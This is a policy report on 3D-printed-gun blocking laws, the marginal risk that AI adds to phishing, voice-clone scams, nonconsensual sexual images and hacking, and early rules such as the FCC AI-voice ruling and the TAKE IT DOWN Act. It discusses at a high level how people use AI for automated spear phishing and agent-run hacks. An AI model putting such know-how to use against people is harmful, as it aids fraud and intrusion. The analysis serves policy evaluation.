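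The condition involves ASTM International, a private organization that publishes technical standards. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), requires the department to check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking the printing of guns on 3D printers. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to set minimum requirements. Selling printers that don't meet them becomes illegal a year later. If there is still no standard in July 2029, the department can stop checking.

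If ASTM publishes a standard by July 2027 and the department takes all the time it is allowed, the ban will begin in mid-2030. A standard published just before the 2029 cutoff could delay the ban until mid-2032. The ban may never begin, because the law doesn't require ASTM to write a standard and printer companies have little reason to help. Fabbaloo's *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* called it "very unlikely" that ASTM would write one. New York, by contrast, has a group whose job is to answer the question.

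California exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, and the department can add other exceptions. Both states restrict sales rather than ownership, but neither ban is limited to new printers, so both appear to cover an owner who sells a used one. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) describes existing machines as exempt, which is true for people who keep them.

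### How many guns come from printers?

Nobody has a good count of 3D-printed guns. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reports that the federal count of privately made guns does not show how many were printed. The California Department of Justice's July 2026 figures give a rough upper limit. Police there recovered 6,940 ghost guns in 2025, including those made from kits, and these were about 13% of the guns in the department's two main categories. If 16% of the ghost guns were printed, the share that Fletcher and colleagues found for privately made guns nationally, police recovered about 1,100 printed guns, or 2% of all those recovered. This is only a guess, because people whose guns end up with the police may differ from people who answer surveys.

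For *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (2024), Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues searched for cases worldwide in news stories, police announcements and social media, and got a few more from experts. They found 186 cases between 2014 and August 2023, 70 of them in the United States. There were fewer than ten a year until 2020 and many more from 2021. The researchers called the production and use of printed guns apparently marginal but widespread. Police had seized guns, parts or equipment in 88% of the cases, and someone had fired a gun in only eight cases.

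The number of cases depends on what police choose to publicize, and the researchers thought more publicity explained part of the rise. Better designs and easier file sharing probably contributed. The rise began before the 2022 rules on gun kits, so those rules can't have started it, though they may have given people another reason to print guns.

Printing guns can be very cheap. The researchers describe a social media user who said he spent about $50 on materials to print guns and parts, then received $21,000 in gift cards for them at an American buyback. The organizers later changed the rules.

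In the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge* (2026), two former ATF officials disagreed about the threat from 3D-printed guns. Carlos Canino, who ran the agency's Los Angeles division, said that printed guns "are not a thing." He had rarely come across a fully printed one and said most ghost guns came from kits. Richard Marianos, a former deputy assistant director, thought printed parts were becoming more viable and worried that such weapons could get past security checks.

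They may be talking about different things. Most of the printed guns that Schaufelbühl and colleagues describe were only partly printed, and some cases involved a small printed part that turns an ordinary pistol into an automatic weapon. Canino could be right that fully printed guns are rare even if printed parts are a growing problem. He began his second posting in Los Angeles in 2019, when anyone could still buy a kit without a background check and so had less reason to print a gun.

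Supporters of the California law point to the trend. *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (2026), from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, cites data from 20 cities as evidence of an escalating threat. Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, analyzed the data and helped announce the bill. An increase from a low level is a reason to prepare, but by itself it is weak evidence of how much violence a printer law would prevent.

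### Why a gun is harder to recognize than a banknote

The proposed software would compare each design with a library of known gun parts and reject close matches. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, likened it to an app that identifies a tree from a photo. An employee of Physna, which develops software for comparing shapes, told the Associated Press that the technology was mature and ready to use. He may be right that software can find shapes similar to a known one, but it is harder to find nearly all gun parts without also rejecting many other designs.

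Gun parts have no watermark. A gun only has to fire, so people can change its design in ways a counterfeiter can't change a banknote, which has to look like the original. Many gun parts also resemble ordinary machine parts, and Udinmwen (2026) warns in *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* that printers may reject harmless components by mistake.

Even a small error rate would matter because nearly all print jobs are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one job in 10,000 is a gun part, and that the software catches 95% of gun parts and wrongly rejects 1% of everything else. Out of a million jobs, it would stop 95 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects, or about 105 harmless objects for each gun part. For at least half of its rejections to be correct, it could wrongly reject at most about one harmless job in 10,500. A banknote detector can plausibly do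 that well because hardly any other picture contains the watermark, but it would be much harder for software that judges shapes.

New York would respond to changing designs by updating the library. The state may add new files and scans of guns that police have seized, and share them with printer companies and software developers. This would help against designs that many people download, but less against new designs, which can be added only after someone finds them.

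Bill Decker, the executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that his group supports both states' legislation but that "it's not going to work." He expected criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere and called the effort more of a political statement.

Supporters can reply that a rule doesn't have to stop everyone. An analysis for the California Legislature noted that printing a gun without a license was already illegal but that there were "no true barriers" to doing it. If blocking stopped people who download a popular file and press a button, making a gun at home would again require some of the skill it used to. This argument is reasonable, and banknote detectors probably work the same way, by discouraging amateurs more than professionals. But how much blocking achieves depends on how many offenders are amateurs, and on whether those who give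 up on printing buy a trafficked gun instead.

### A few large companies and many small ones

The printer market may be concentrated enough for a rule to have some effect. After New York passed its law, prosecutors asked three companies, Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, to put blocking technology in every printer they sell in the United States, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge*. The Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* suggests that companies may change their printers for all markets rather than make special ones for New York and California.

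Open-source printers are a bigger problem. Their designs and software are public, and owners often change both. The central banks could keep much of their system confidential, and New York must likewise prevent people from publishing its library of gun files. A large company can sign a confidentiality agreement, but that would be hard for a volunteer project that publishes all its work. An early version of the California bill would have let companies comply by making a printer accept files from only one approved program, which would have locked out independent software. The final law neither mentions nor forbids that option.

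California partly addressed this objection by dropping the crime of disabling the software from its bill. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thought the provision would effectively criminalize independent open-source software. The earlier bill required an intent to make guns, so someone who changed the software for another reason should have been safe, though they might have had to convince a prosecutor that they had no such intent.

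Printers sold before the bans begin also limit what either law can do. Decker estimated that the number of 3D printers worldwide had grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than three million. Companies can keep selling printers without blocking technology in both states until the bans begin, and buyers may use them for years afterwards. Central banks had the same problem with old copiers, so this is a reason to expect slow results rather than none.

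### What lawful users could lose

People use 3D printers to make toys, artificial limbs and airplane parts. A person who can't copy a banknote usually loses nothing, but a workshop could lose a day's work if its printer rejects a harmless bracket. New York's exemption for gunsmiths wouldn't help that workshop. New York and California could each reduce the harm by requiring a quick appeal or letting trusted businesses buy unrestricted machines. California's law allows its Department of Justice to create such exceptions, while New York's legislature would probably have to amend the law.

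The effect on privacy depends on where the software runs. If the printer checks the design itself, nobody else needs to see the design. If it sends each design to a company's server, the company could see an inventor's unpatented product or a patient's medical device. Companies may prefer a server because it makes the library easier to update and keep secret. Neither law says where the check must happen. EFF argues that print blocking is unworkable and would harm privacy, competition and free expression. The harm to privacy would be much smaller if the standards required printers to do the check themselves and forbade companies from keeping the designs.

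Opponents are also likely to raise constitutional claims. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a 2026 case about a ban on distributing gun files, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that purely functional files may fall outside the First Amendment if the plaintiffs fail to show that the files express anything, according to Long Island Business News. The ruling helps states that restrict gun files. But blocking technology would check every design, including a sculptor's, before anyone could print it. Challengers could call that a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs, which US courts rarely allow. Their case would be stronger if the software often rejected lawful designs.

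Much of this dispute is about error rates, which New York's working group could measure before anyone has to buy a new printer. It could test the software on gun designs its developers have never seen and on a large sample of ordinary parts, then publish how many of each the software rejects. If the software misses many gun designs or rejects many ordinary parts, the law lets the group say that blocking is not feasible.

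## How much cheaper has AI made familiar abuses?

AI has almost certainly made personalized scam emails and hacking cheaper, and attacks that use AI seem to have become much more common since September 2026. The added harm is harder to estimate, because a cheaper attempt still has to get past filters, deceive somebody and bring in money that the offender can keep. Sexual images made without consent are an exception, because the maker doesn't have to deceive the victim.

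### Working out what AI adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk, the harm a technology adds to what was already possible. They designed it for open-weight models, AI models whose files anyone can download, run and alter. It works for AI in general if the comparison is with the tools people had before. The method has six steps:

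1. Name the threat, including who the offender is, what resources he has and what he does. Finding flaws in software and writing malicious programs are different threats, for instance, although people often discuss both as "cybersecurity".
2. Establish how much of the harm already happens without the technology.
3. Establish what already limits it, such as spam filters, platforms' rules and criminal law.
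4. Look for evidence of what the technology adds, given those defenses. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little, and a filter that catches phishing written by people may also catch phishing written by machines.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond, perhaps with the same technology.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different abuses against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six was enough to show that open models had made an abuse more harmful, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

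Cheaper attempts and greater harm are easiest to confuse at the fourth step. The harm from a fraud is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gang sends 1,000 targeted emails a month, 2% of them succeed and each success costs the victim $500. The victims lose $10,000 a month. AI then lets the gang send 20,000 emails a month, but better filters and warier recipients cut the success rate to 0.2%. The victims' losses double to $20,000 a month, so someone who measured the harm by counting emails would wrongly report a 20-fold increase.

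The method can also miss harm that builds up over many releases. If each new model adds 10% to the harm that was possible before it, the possible harm more than doubles after eight releases, but a reviewer who compares each model with the previous one will find only a small increase every time. Comparing each model with what was possible at a fixed date, such as 2022, would show the total increase. But the developer of the ninth model could fairly object that withholding it would prevent only the last 10%. The step-by-step comparison is therefore more useful for deciding about a single release, and the fixed date for a legislature reviewing whether its old laws are still adequate.

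*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and available elsewhere. But it warns that a comparison made at release doesn't show how much harm the model will eventually cause, because other people can, for example, retrain an open-weight model and weaken its safeguards. The paper therefore recommends specifying in advance what should trigger a new evaluation.

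### Targeted phishing

A phishing message is made to look trustworthy so that the recipient will click a link or hand over a password. Before AI, an offender could send one message to millions of people for almost nothing, or research a single person and write to her about her job and colleagues. AI does little to reduce the cost of mass mailings, but it can do the research and writing that made targeted messages expensive.

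An early study, Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), modeled the cost of producing propaganda posts in bulk and found that a language model could cut it by up to 70%. The model would start to save money once about a quarter of its output was usable. That threshold makes sense if checking a draft takes about a quarter as long as writing a post, since a propagandist who checked four drafts to find a good one would then break even.

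A 70% saving is small compared with the drop from 50 cents to 0.2 cents a call in the hypothetical phone fraud. If a person has to check every message, checking soon becomes most of the cost. A machine that works without supervision could save far more.

Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested a tool that does the whole job. It gathers information about each target, builds a profile of what might deceive that person, then writes and sends the email. The researchers divided 101 people into four groups and recorded how many clicked the link:

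| Emails | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing emails | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with human help | 56% |

The automated emails worked 4.5 times as well as the arbitrary ones, a difference too large to be due to chance. The tie with the experts is much less certain because each group had only about 25 people. The true rate for the automated emails could be from about 35% to 73%, and the experts' rate is just as uncertain.

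The marginal risk also depends on the offender. A phisher who already wrote good emails by hand would save time but get no more clicks. Someone who couldn't write a convincing email in the target's language would save time and get more clicks. Human help added two percentage points to the click rate, which could easily be chance, so an offender might reasonably decide not to pay for it.

Suppose a targeted email takes half an hour of work at $20 an hour, and a successful fraud brings in $500. The offender breaks even if one email in 50 succeeds. If software writes the email for 10 cents, he needs only one in 5,000 to succeed. He can afford to write to people he would once have ignored because they had too little money or seemed too careful.

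A recipient who clicks may still lose nothing. They may notice that the website is fake, the bank may stop the payment, and the thief needs a way to move the money. Heiding and colleagues also found that AI could help defenders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, detected well over 90% of phishing emails, including some that had seemed harmless to people, and raised few false alarms. Checking every incoming email this way would have been expensive for a mail provider in 2024, but the falling price of AI helps defenders too.

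### How fast the price is falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, getting 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. Estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

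Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level of performance. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. At the initial rate, a task that costs $1,000 when AI first becomes able to do it would cost about $13 after a year. If some kinds of crime follow the same pattern, high costs may protect people only briefly after the first demonstration.

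These are prices for answering exam questions, and they apply only to the part of a crime that AI does. Suppose a fraud costs $1 per attempt, with 10 cents going to AI and 90 cents to phone numbers, bank accounts and human labor. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI would cut the cost of an attempt to about 91 cents. Further falls could not bring it below 90 cents unless AI also took over some of the remaining work.

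### Cloned voices

Scammers impersonated their victims' relatives long before software could copy a voice. They had to rely on panic, a bad phone line or a victim who was hard of hearing, and the victim's main protection was knowing what the relative sounded like. Voice cloning weakens that protection, but the victim can still hang up and call the relative's usual number.

The cost of a cloned voice depends on how the offender uses it. The 2024 imitation of President Biden went out on thousands of calls, so making it cost very little per call, whatever the price of the software. An offender who imitates a grandson needs a recording of that grandson and his grandmother's phone number, and somebody has to hold the conversation unless a model can. Cloning should therefore have reduced the cost of impersonating famous people more than the cost of impersonating relatives.

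*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks that involved AI or probably did, includes several such cases. The earliest is a fake kidnapping in April 2023 that used a cloned voice, although the list marks AI's role as only "suspected". In 2024 offenders tried to impersonate the heads of LastPass, WPP, Ferrari and Wiz. The list describes all four as attempts, but they are not good evidence that cloned voices usually fail, because a large company that detects a fake call has reason to publicize it, while a family that loses its savings may be ashamed to report it and may never learn whether the voice was real.

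Measuring the success rate properly would require an experiment like the one on phishing. Researchers could have some people hear a clone of a relative's voice and others hear a stranger claiming to be that relative, then compare how many in each group believe the voice is real. The difference would measure how much cloning raises the success rate.

The steady number of American robocalls is weak evidence about the effect of voice cloning, since playing a recorded message already cost almost nothing. AI could have made the calls more persuasive without increasing their number.

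### Many attempts, fewer losses

Many more people report receiving scam attempts than report losing money to them. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 17% of American adults said they had been scammed out of money, and a quarter said they had given away personal information. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), based on a survey of 4,682 adults, also found that 17% had lost money to a cyberattack or digital scam, including those who later got it back.

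If 58 of every 100 adults get at least one suspicious message or call a day, those 100 adults receive more than 21,000 a year. Seventeen of them have ever lost money to a scam. Even if all 17 had lost it just once, and within the past year, fewer than one contact in 1,200 would have succeeded. The true rate is probably much lower, because many of the losses must be older, but this estimate leaves out scams that people never recognized.

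The surveys don't measure AI's share of either number, and a lifetime total changes too slowly to reveal a recent increase. They do suggest that for most scams, finding someone who believes the message is harder than sending it. Sending more messages to people who already ignore dozens a week may achieve little, so AI probably adds more harm by making each message convincing than by increasing the number sent. Consumer Reports also blames poorly regulated payment platforms, which make it easier to collect money from people who are fooled.

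### Sexual images made without consent

Filters, skepticism and banks do much less to limit this abuse, because the victim doesn't have to answer a call or believe a lie. The person who makes the image may want to humiliate her rather than make money, in which case there is no break-even response rate. When the image becomes easier to make, almost nothing else prevents at least some of the harm, which grows if he shares it.

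People used Photoshop to make sexualized images of real people long before AI could generate pictures, but each image took some skill and separate work. By 2020, according to a study that Kapoor and colleagues cite, an automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Users could retrain later open-weight image models to depict a particular person, and once someone shared such a model, other people needed little skill to use it.

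Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged that open models posed considerable marginal risk here. They cited several real incidents and "vast amounts" of such images, but no before-and-after rate of victimization. The estimate of added risk depends heavily on the baseline. AI replaced Photoshop work that few people could do or would bother with. The newer models added less to what the Telegram service already offered, but that service itself relied on machine learning, an earlier form of AI. An analysis that began in 2020 would include the service's 100,000 images in the baseline.

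Defending against the software itself is hard. Many image models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, so nobody can recall the existing copies. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to target models specially trained to make these images, and to stop the images from spreading. One nonprofit, for instance, coordinates the removal of known images across several platforms. This helps only after an image has been made, and it doesn't reach private or encrypted channels.

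### Hacking flaws that were not worth finding

Finding one obscure flaw is worth a human hacker's effort when the product has millions of users. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models change which attacks are worthwhile. A model can look for thousands of easy flaws in products with only thousands of users each. It can also tailor an attack to each victim instead of using whatever works on everyone.

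Suppose a flaw in a program with 2,000 users is worth $2,000 to a thief, and finding it takes $5,000 worth of an expert's time. The program is safe even if no one has protected it. If a model can find the flaw for $50, the program becomes a target, and its maker may be a small company that has never employed a security specialist.

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues considered some of these attacks still too expensive to use widely. If an attack cost $10 then, all of it for AI, and the price fell at Roodman and Bye's average rate, it would cost about 20 cents by late 2026. This estimate is rough because exam scores may be a poor measure of hacking ability and the companies that make the best models try to block such use.

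In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding as low, because hackers already had software that searched for flaws automatically and there was no evidence that they had succeeded in using open models for it. The researchers also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and use them.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their own software. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, concluded from the public evidence that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that major organizations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. These are flaws that defenders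 found, not attacks. The increase may be good news, because a company can repair a flaw it knows about. But until customers install the repair, attackers can also learn from the disclosure where to look.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

On November 3, 2026, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that discoveries of flaws had surged, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them.

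Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were having AI agents carry out hacks, using software originally written for specialists who test their clients' defenses. They ran it on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to commercial models. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave typical attackers no new abilities.

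Both statements can be true, because the attacks in the second used old weaknesses rather than the newly discovered ones. Part of any rise in AI-assisted attacks could also come from the same hackers switching to better tools, in which case total attacks would rise by less.

The NCSC's account also shows that AI can add risk even where it doesn't let hackers do anything new. An organization that has left an old flaw unrepaired for years may have escaped attack only because nobody had taken the trouble, and AI makes the attack easier. Someone applying the marginal risk method could miss this added risk by asking only whether AI gives hackers new abilities.

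### What breach reports count

The most striking figures come from Japan, where companies must report breaches of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. The commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorized access a month from April to June 2026, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on Nippon.com. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, a rise from about 10 a day to 52. Companies had already filed 1,256 reports in the previous fiscal year, so a new duty to report can't explain the rise.

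The number of attacks may have grown much less than the number of reports. When a hacker breaks into a company that stores data for others, each of its clients may file a report. On November 13 an attack on one such company, Plaid, affected about 2,200 businesses, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If they all reported it, that single attack would produce more reports than the commission received from April 1 to October 16. News of the surge may also have led companies to search their systems and discover older breaches.

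Still, some of the increase is probably real. A private survey of breaches at providers of business services found fewer than ten a month until the summer, and 52 in November. If the survey counted each provider only once, reports from clients didn't inflate that figure. The role of AI is less certain. *Double Trouble* reports only that many of the breaches are "thought to" involve AI, although the timing fits the NCSC's account.

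*AI Hacking Incidents* counts only attacks with some sign of AI. It lists 5 for 2023 and these for later years:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did some of the hacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

According to its introduction, the list records only what companies, governments and reporters chose to publish. Investigators now look for traces of AI, and reporters want stories about it, so the total would have risen somewhat even if hackers had not changed their methods. Only 57 of the 289 entries come from two or more independent publishers. The change in what AI did is harder to explain by publicity alone. The share of listed attacks in which AI did some of the hacking rose from zero to 16% and then to 45%, though reporters may well prefer to cover a hack by an AI agent than one in which somebody used a chatbot to polish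 an email.

Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The September poll came just as the NCSC's "marked rise" was beginning, so it would have missed most of any similar increase in the United States. Polls of individuals can also miss attacks on companies, because customers may not learn for months, if ever, that someone has copied their data.

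## What have the first rules on AI-enabled calls, images and fraud done?

Most of the first rules apply older laws to AI or give new duties to the companies that carry calls and host images. They have led to some fines and settlements, but there is little evidence so far that any of them has reduced the abuse.

### AI voices and the 1991 robocall law

On February 8, 2024, the FCC announced that a voice generated by AI counts as "artificial" under the 1991 robocall law. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) gives the reason that no person is speaking. The ruling covers copies of real people's voices, invented voices, and AI that holds a conversation. A caller who uses such a voice needs the recipient's prior consent, which must be in writing for a sales call, and the message must start by identifying who is responsible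 for it.

The FCC's ruling interpreted an existing law, so it created no new offense. The agency had already said in November 2023 that cloned voices seemed to be covered, and nobody who commented disagreed. The ruling's main benefit was probably certainty. A state attorney general who sues over a cloned voice can rely on the lack of consent, without proving that the caller meant to deceive anyone. A company might also have argued that an AI agent able to answer questions is equivalent to a live caller, but the FCC said the law makes no such exception.

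The agency also hoped that the consent requirement would make people more cautious about AI calls they had not agreed to. That can help only if recipients realize that the voice is artificial, which a good clone is meant to prevent.

*Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate* (Barrington, 2025) calls the ruling a ban on AI robocalls and cites it as proof that targeted, binding regulation can work. But AI calls are still legal with consent, and the paper gives no figures on how many illegal ones the ruling prevented. YouMail estimates that total robocalls fell by only about 1% between 2024 and 2025. AI calls might have multiplied without the ruling, but we can't tell from a total that includes every kind of robocall.

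The FCC later proposed requiring callers who use an AI voice to say so at the start of the call, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*. The proposal would have exempted people with disabilities who use AI to speak on the phone from the rules on artificial voices. An honest business could easily comply with a disclosure rule, but a swindler imitating someone's grandson would ignore it.

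### The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their votes for November. The FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024) describes how Kramer, a political consultant, arranged it. He wrote the script, and an acquaintance made the recording for $150 with commercial voice software. A calling company then placed 9,581 calls in one evening, so the recording cost less than 2 cents per call.

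Kramer had the calls display a phone number linked to a former state party chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. He told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a local number.

AI made Kramer's calls cheaper and quicker to prepare, but it probably wasn't essential to them. An impressionist could have recorded the same message, perhaps for a few hundred dollars, and deceptive political robocalls are older than voice cloning. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent calls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the 1991 law.

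The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 per call, for harmful spoofing under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the agency did not accuse him of breaking the 1991 law. The February ruling on AI voices therefore wasn't the basis for the fine, and Kramer could have faced the same penalty if he had hired an impressionist. The FCC did say that a cloned voice can be further evidence of an intent to deceive.

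Kramer never gave the FCC a substantive answer to the proposed fine. He later said he would not pay it, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

New Hampshire also charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. At his trial, he admitted organizing the calls but said he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll without the national party's sanction. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in the state. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on every count.

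Juries don't explain their verdicts, so the acquittal doesn't prove that the state's laws were inadequate. The defense relied on details of the election and of the message's wording that few other cases would share. A law against deceiving voters by imitating any real person's voice would have weakened the argument about wording.

### What the phone company paid

Lingo Telecom, the originating provider for some of the calls, signed 3,978 of them with an A, the highest caller ID rating. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine and settled for $1 million in August 2024. Lingo also agreed to appoint a compliance officer and change its procedures.

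Knowing a customer well doesn't help a phone company much if the customer passes on calls for strangers. The FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024) says that Lingo had researched its customer, Life Corporation, and had carried its calls for 16 years. But Kramer had hired Voice Broadcasting, which used Life's equipment, and Life sent the calls to Lingo. Life had promised to verify that its own customers had a right to the numbers they displayed, and Lingo did nothing further to check.

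The settlement came to about $250 for each call that Lingo signed. A phone company earns at most a few cents on a short call, so a modest chance of such a penalty should make it more careful. The signing rule let the FCC pursue a company with money and a business to protect, whereas Kramer refused to pay. Kramer was also an American who admitted what he had done, which made him a much easier target than a fraudster overseas.

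A bill introduced in Congress shortly before the February ruling would have doubled the fine for using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. Doubling the fine would do little to deter callers who don't expect to pay it.

### The petition for political AI calls

On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group that planned to spend $175 million on that year's congressional elections, asked the FCC to relax the consent rule so that anyone could make noncommercial political calls to cell phones with a recorded or AI voice without prior consent. According to the Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), callers would have to meet the conditions that already apply to such calls to home landlines: make no more than three calls to a number in 30 days, offer an automated way to opt out, and keep their own do-not-call lists.

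The group argues that AI would help it reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Its president, David McIntosh, also objected that the FCC already exempts some calls about deliveries and bank accounts. He said talking to voters deserves at least as much constitutional protection as "a delivery update," according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

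This complaint about consistency is reasonable, since political speech usually gets more protection than business messages. But someone expecting a package has a reason to want the call, while a voter may have had no contact with the group calling. The Supreme Court's 2020 decision on debt collection calls is also an awkward precedent for exempting political calls, because the Court struck out an exemption that favored one kind of speech. Charities could make the same objection here.

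Club for Growth also says that these are not robocalls, because a person starts each call before an AI agent conducts the interview (Shepardson (2026), *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*, which also reports critics' replies). Under the FCC's 2024 ruling, the calls still need consent because they use an AI voice, regardless of who dials.

It may not add much to the cost either, since someone paid $18 an hour to click a button once a second adds half a cent to each attempt. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) also covers a petition that raises this issue for texts. The petitioner, Joe Shields, wants the agency to treat a system as an autodialer if a person merely clicks "send" to transmit thousands of texts an hour.

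The National Consumer Law Center's main objection is that the limit applies to each caller separately (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). If 40 campaigns and advocacy groups each made their three calls, a voter would get 120 calls a month, or four a day. The center also objects that a caller would have ten days to honor a request to stop. That seems less serious, because the same caller could make at most two more calls in that time.

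EPIC told the FCC that there is no workable definition of a political call. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, warned that an AI agent could make false promises about a candidate or give voters inaccurate information. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation."

*FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) notes that some laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply under the exemption. But the consent rule is easier to enforce, and Kramer's acquittal suggests how difficult it can be to enforce the other laws. The exemption would help honest political callers, but it would also remove the consent rule as a way to stop dishonest ones.

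The petition was still pending on October 20. On October 30, four days before the election, EPIC was still publicizing its case against the petition.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became federal law on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It also requires online platforms to remove such images. If the image shows an adult, the crime has further conditions, including that the publisher intended to cause harm or actually caused it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

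The act covers both real photographs and "digital forgeries," which it defines to include images made with AI or ordinary editing software, so a victim doesn't have to prove which tool someone used. It doesn't punish a person who makes a fake image of an adult and keeps it private. Many states had already made it a crime to share intimate images without consent, so the federal offense partly duplicates their laws and helps most in states whose laws left out fakes.

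The removal duty applies to websites and apps that mainly host material from their users, but not to email or internet access providers. Since May 19, 2026, these sites and apps have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The person must identify the image, sign the request and state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The FTC enforces the duty and can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

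Fast removal can prevent much of the harm, because each new viewer may save or forward the image. The removal duty also helps when the victim doesn't know who posted it. But a slightly altered copy may not count as identical, and then the victim has to find it and request removal again. As with the opt-out rule for email, the person the law is meant to protect has to do much of the work.

Critics worry more about wrongful removals. Barrington, who supports regulation, says the act is "troubled by overbreadth and misuse risks." She still wants people to have an enforceable right to have synthetic images removed if they say the images show them. But someone could make that claim falsely to suppress a news photograph or a rival's lawful pornography, and the platform has only two days to check.

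A platform also has a strong incentive to remove whatever people complain about. Suppose the penalty for wrongly refusing a removal request is $50,000, and wrongly removing an image costs the platform a dollar in lost advertising. If the FTC punished every wrongful refusal, the platform would save money on average by removing any image with more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being covered by the law. Even if the FTC punished only one wrongful refusal in a hundred, the threshold would be about 1 in 500.

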